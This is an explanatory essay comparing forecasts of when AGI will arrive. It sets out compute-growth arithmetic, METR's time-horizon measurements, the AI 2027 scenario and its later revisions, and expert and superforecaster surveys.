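Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years and those who expect it around 2050 mostly accept similar figures for the growth of computing power. They disagree about how much more computing power AGI needs, whether today's systems lack something that more computing power won't supply, and how much AI will speed up its own development. The earliest forecast dates now depend mainly on that speed-up.

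### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher, and nearly any other job that people can do remotely. He made the case in an essay series, *Situational Awareness*, in a chapter called *From GPT-4 to AGI*. It has four premises:

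- Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, and better algorithms add about the same again.
- Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOM, while ability rose from a preschooler's level to that of a smart high-school student.
- Effective compute will grow by about 5 more OOM by the end of 2027, so ability should make another jump of the same size, to the level of an expert.
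- "Unhobbling" will turn chatbots into agents that can work alone for weeks. This is Aschenbrenner's word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or operate a computer.

The count of gains from compute and algorithms has held up well. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in 2.3 years. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 3 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would add another 2.3. Nobody outside the companies can confirm the recent part of this trend.

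The weakest premise is the conversion of computing power into school grades. GPT-4 did better than most high-school students on exams, but it could not do an ordinary day's office work. Developers also measure nothing on which the steps from preschooler to student to expert are equal. Counting OOMs therefore gives no reason to place AGI 5 OOM above GPT-4 rather than 3 or 12. Aschenbrenner calls comparisons with human intelligence flawed and says that progress could stall if developers run out of text. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that the extrapolation may fail but argues that the possibility still deserves attention.

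Unhobbling is the hardest premise to measure, but later developments have supported much of it. Aschenbrenner cited experiments with the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOM more compute during play could replace about 1 OOM of training compute. He reasoned that if the same held for language models, letting them think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes might be equivalent to 3 OOM more training compute. Reasoning models appeared within months of his argument, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was worth an estimated 2.3 OOM.

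### What slower hardware would cost in years

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold (4.7 OOM) in four years. The table shows how long the same gain would take if compute grew more slowly. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth, with both measured in OOM per year.

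| Growth in training compute | Algorithms still improve 3× a year | Algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, the trend since 2020 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2.5× a year, the recent growth in chip sales | 5.4 years | 7.0 years |
| 1.49× a year, with spending frozen and only chips improving | 7.2 years | 16.1 years |

Even a complete freeze in spending adds only about three years to the timeline if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, but it adds twelve if the dependence is total. The evidence suggests something in between. A forecaster who expects spending to level off therefore needs to estimate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, as well as the price of chips.

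### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

In an addendum to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner argued that the rapid growth of this decade can't last. He reasoned that raising spending from a million dollars to hundreds of billions and adapting chips to AI are one-time gains, and that laboratories will eventually have hired most of the people able to do the research. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued similarly in 2025 that the inputs to AI can't keep growing at current rates much past 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows.

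The argument depends on three premises: that these inputs drive progress, that they will reach limits around 2030, and that nothing will replace them. The limits on spending and chip supply are well supported. The last premise is less certain, because AI systems could take over some of the research.

The conclusion also does not imply that AGI is likely by 2030. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much more effective compute AGI needs, and gives each of the next 20 OOM a 5% chance of being the one that suffices. At the recent pace of 1.18 OOM a year, the chance of AGI arriving is about 6% a year. If spending stops growing, this falls to about 3%, or 1.5% if algorithmic progress slows too. AGI is then more likely to arrive in any one of the next few years than in any one year of the 2040s, but the total chance over four years at the fast pace is only 24%. To conclude that AGI by 2030 is more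 likely than not, the forecaster needs separate evidence that the requirement is close, because the limits on growth do not provide it.

Slower growth also does not have to mean a long delay. If AGI were still 3 OOM away when spending froze in 2030, better chips and algorithmic progress would cover the distance in 4.6 years, provided algorithmic progress did not depend on compute growth. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, it would take about ten years.

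### METR's time horizon

Time horizons offer a more measurable scale than school grades. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits an S-shaped curve:

**Chance of success = σ(slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length))**

The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. METR also reports a shorter horizon, at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

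From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth since 2024 has been faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the current doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure has become less informative for forecasters.

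Small changes in the trend have a large effect on dates. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The total would be 21 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 38 months if each took 10% more. The gap widens for longer tasks, and nobody knows what horizon corresponds to replacing a person.

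### The slowdown paper

A common objection to extrapolating time horizons is that a straight line on a graph doesn't explain what produced it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* supplies a cause, since in its model both the horizon and algorithmic progress depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also assume that compute for training and compute for experiments grow together. Since both time horizons and compute have grown at steady rates, it follows that

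**Future growth of horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of horizon ÷ past growth of compute)**

with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

The researchers estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars to FLOP with assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully it used them. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these estimates and forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

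| Milestone | Delay from slower growth in compute |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The paper presents the scenario as mainly illustrative.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in compute but hardly in methods. Ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer, and a straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well. The support is weaker than this fit suggests, because they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the returns to compute seemed to shrink for the largest models. When they allowed for shrinking returns,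 the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

More recent measurements supersede these dates. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. If a model can handle 16-hour tasks in spring 2026, then even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would reach one-month tasks by about early 2028, before or around the start of the projected slowdown. At four months per doubling, they would do so in spring 2027. Slower compute growth would still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

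The horizon has also recently grown much faster than the growth of compute would explain, so the link between them is less fixed than the formula implies. Effective compute that grows 1.18 OOM a year should double the horizon every 6.8 months, close to the older trend. A doubling every four months would need nearly 100-fold yearly growth in effective compute, or algorithms that improve about 20-fold a year. Training on tasks with checkable answers is a likely reason for the acceleration.

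### The compute behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A scenario this detailed was unlikely to match events exactly.

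The hardware figures come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). He expected chips to become 1.35 times more efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, which together would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share to rise, so its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027.

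The table compares some of Dean's figures with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Dean | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| World total, end of 2027 | 100 million | About 136 million if sales grow 2.5-fold a year |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
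| OpenAI's compute for experiments, 2024 | 4% | Most of it |

Dean's forecast of total supply was slightly too low, a good result for a projection made during a boom. He was less accurate about wafers. He thought they were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, but AI chips already account for more than half of TSMC's N3 output. His figure for experiments looks much too low, although part of the gap may come from counting unreleased models and synthetic data separately.

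The forecast also requires computing power to become far more concentrated. Dean expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to use 43% of the world total by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the three together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of those in use.

But in the scenario, superintelligence comes from faster AI research, not more hardware. The leading model of early 2027 has used 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its successors add the same amount by December, so training compute only doubles during the year. Over the same period, AI research in Dean's table goes from 4 times the normal pace to 2,000 times. He says that the forecasts of chip production and ownership are informed by public evidence and largely independent of the story, but that the later stages depend on it far more. The 2,000-fold speed-up is therefore the premise most open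 to doubt.

### How the later models changed the date

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that placed full automation of coding three to five years later than its *AI 2027* model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The project calls this milestone the "automated coder" and considers it reached when the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

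By April 2026 the forecasts had become earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's newer data, a shorter doubling time and the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needed at 80% success from three years to one.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for its sensitivity. Changing one of that model's 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters and gives the later date in its title. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

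Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that time horizons had serious weaknesses and added forecasts based on revenue and on "uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially, then

**Wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That implies a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, until spring 2028.

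Present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 to spring 2030. The doubling time matters as much, since the date would be early 2030 if it were ten months instead of five. The five-month estimate comes partly from staff surveys with different participants.

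The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is only modest evidence for those dates, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and combined each method with the same model of effective compute. They acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay this period further.

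### Whether the tests resemble real work

METR needs tasks that it can time and grade, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real tasks than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predict. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than these forecasts implied.

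A constant gap between tests and real work would matter little. If horizons on real work were ten times shorter than on tests but also doubled every four months, they would reach any given length only 13 months later. A widening gap would matter more, because horizons on real work would then be growing more slowly than horizons on tests. Naam's evidence suggests that the gap is widening, but it covers only a few months and includes little data from Anthropic.

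Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust dates read directly from METR's chart. It has less force against forecasts based on uplift, which try to measure the effect of AI on real work. But uplift is hard to measure, because workers are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them.

### Abilities that more compute may not supply

In 2024 Aschenbrenner listed several things that models lacked, including long-term memory, the ability to use a computer, and the habit of thinking before answering. Developers made rapid progress on the last two within about a year, without vastly larger training runs. This supports the view that some apparent barriers are problems of training. But it is weak evidence of how soon developers will solve long-term memory, on which GPT-5 still scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

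Compute-based models have no good way to represent a missing ability, so forecasters usually adjust the result. For *AI 2027*, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still moves his forecasts later, though by less, both to allow for unknown problems and because data may be harder to produce than the model assumes.

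Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggests that poor judgement or unreliable motives could hold back coding agents even if their technical skill keeps improving. The uplift data already include some of this effect. But if reliability improves more slowly than skill, it will eventually limit how useful the agents are, and uplift will grow more slowly than the current trend implies.

### When AI speeds up AI research

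An appendix to the slowdown paper drops the assumption that compute is the only limit on research, and gives research staff about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, total research labour would have to grow at least fivefold a year to make up for the slower growth of compute, which human hiring can't achieve but AI agents might.

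The newest evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although they had earlier found overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

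If overall progress stayed at twice its old pace, the 50,000-fold gain that took four years in the earlier example would take two. Across METR's range, it would take 1.3 to 3.1 years. Faster algorithms could also offset weaker hardware. If algorithmic progress doubled from 0.48 to 0.95 OOM a year and spending froze, the same gain would take 4.2 years, about as long as at present rates.

That calculation is too favourable if researchers can't test ideas without more chips. Dean expected experiments to take 35% of the leading company's compute by late 2027 because cheap AI labour would make hardware a growing bottleneck. The AI Futures Project now also allows for the time needed to train a new model after finding a better method, which makes very fast acceleration less likely. Its forecasts still require the speed-up to grow well beyond a factor of two, and a single company's estimate can't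 show that it will.

### The latest forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, so the size of the revision calls for some caution.

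In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings, which mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Government action or an agreement among laboratories could delay all these dates.

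Broader groups of forecasters give later dates for different milestones. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had forecasts for two of these. The first is "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of language and exam tests and play an old video game. The second is stricter and also requires a robot to assemble a model car.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute panel survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80% likely.

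| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
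| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Since the chance of that is put at 80%, the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

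### How much of the disagreement concerns hardware

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and conditions. A system could do AI research better than any person and still fall short of the best tenth of professionals in some other occupation. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

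Different views of hardware can't explain much of the rest. If spending on training froze today and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, effective compute would still grow by about 7 orders of magnitude by 2050, more than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would grow by more than 15 orders of magnitude. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore believe that it needs an enormous amount of additional compute, that compute alone won't produce it, or that progress in algorithms will nearly stop.

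The AI Futures Project's revisions also had little to do with chips. It attributed its April 2026 revision to measured abilities and its November revision to the pace of research. Halstead noted in August that the model's input data, which include compute, had not changed since December 2025, although he had since become more optimistic about AI spending. The forecasts moved by more than a year in that time.

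Hardware has more influence on the later part of each forecast. The AI Futures Project says its probabilities spread out over later years partly because it expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly then. If AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030, chip prices and how much algorithms depend on compute will largely determine whether the remaining wait is five years or several decades.
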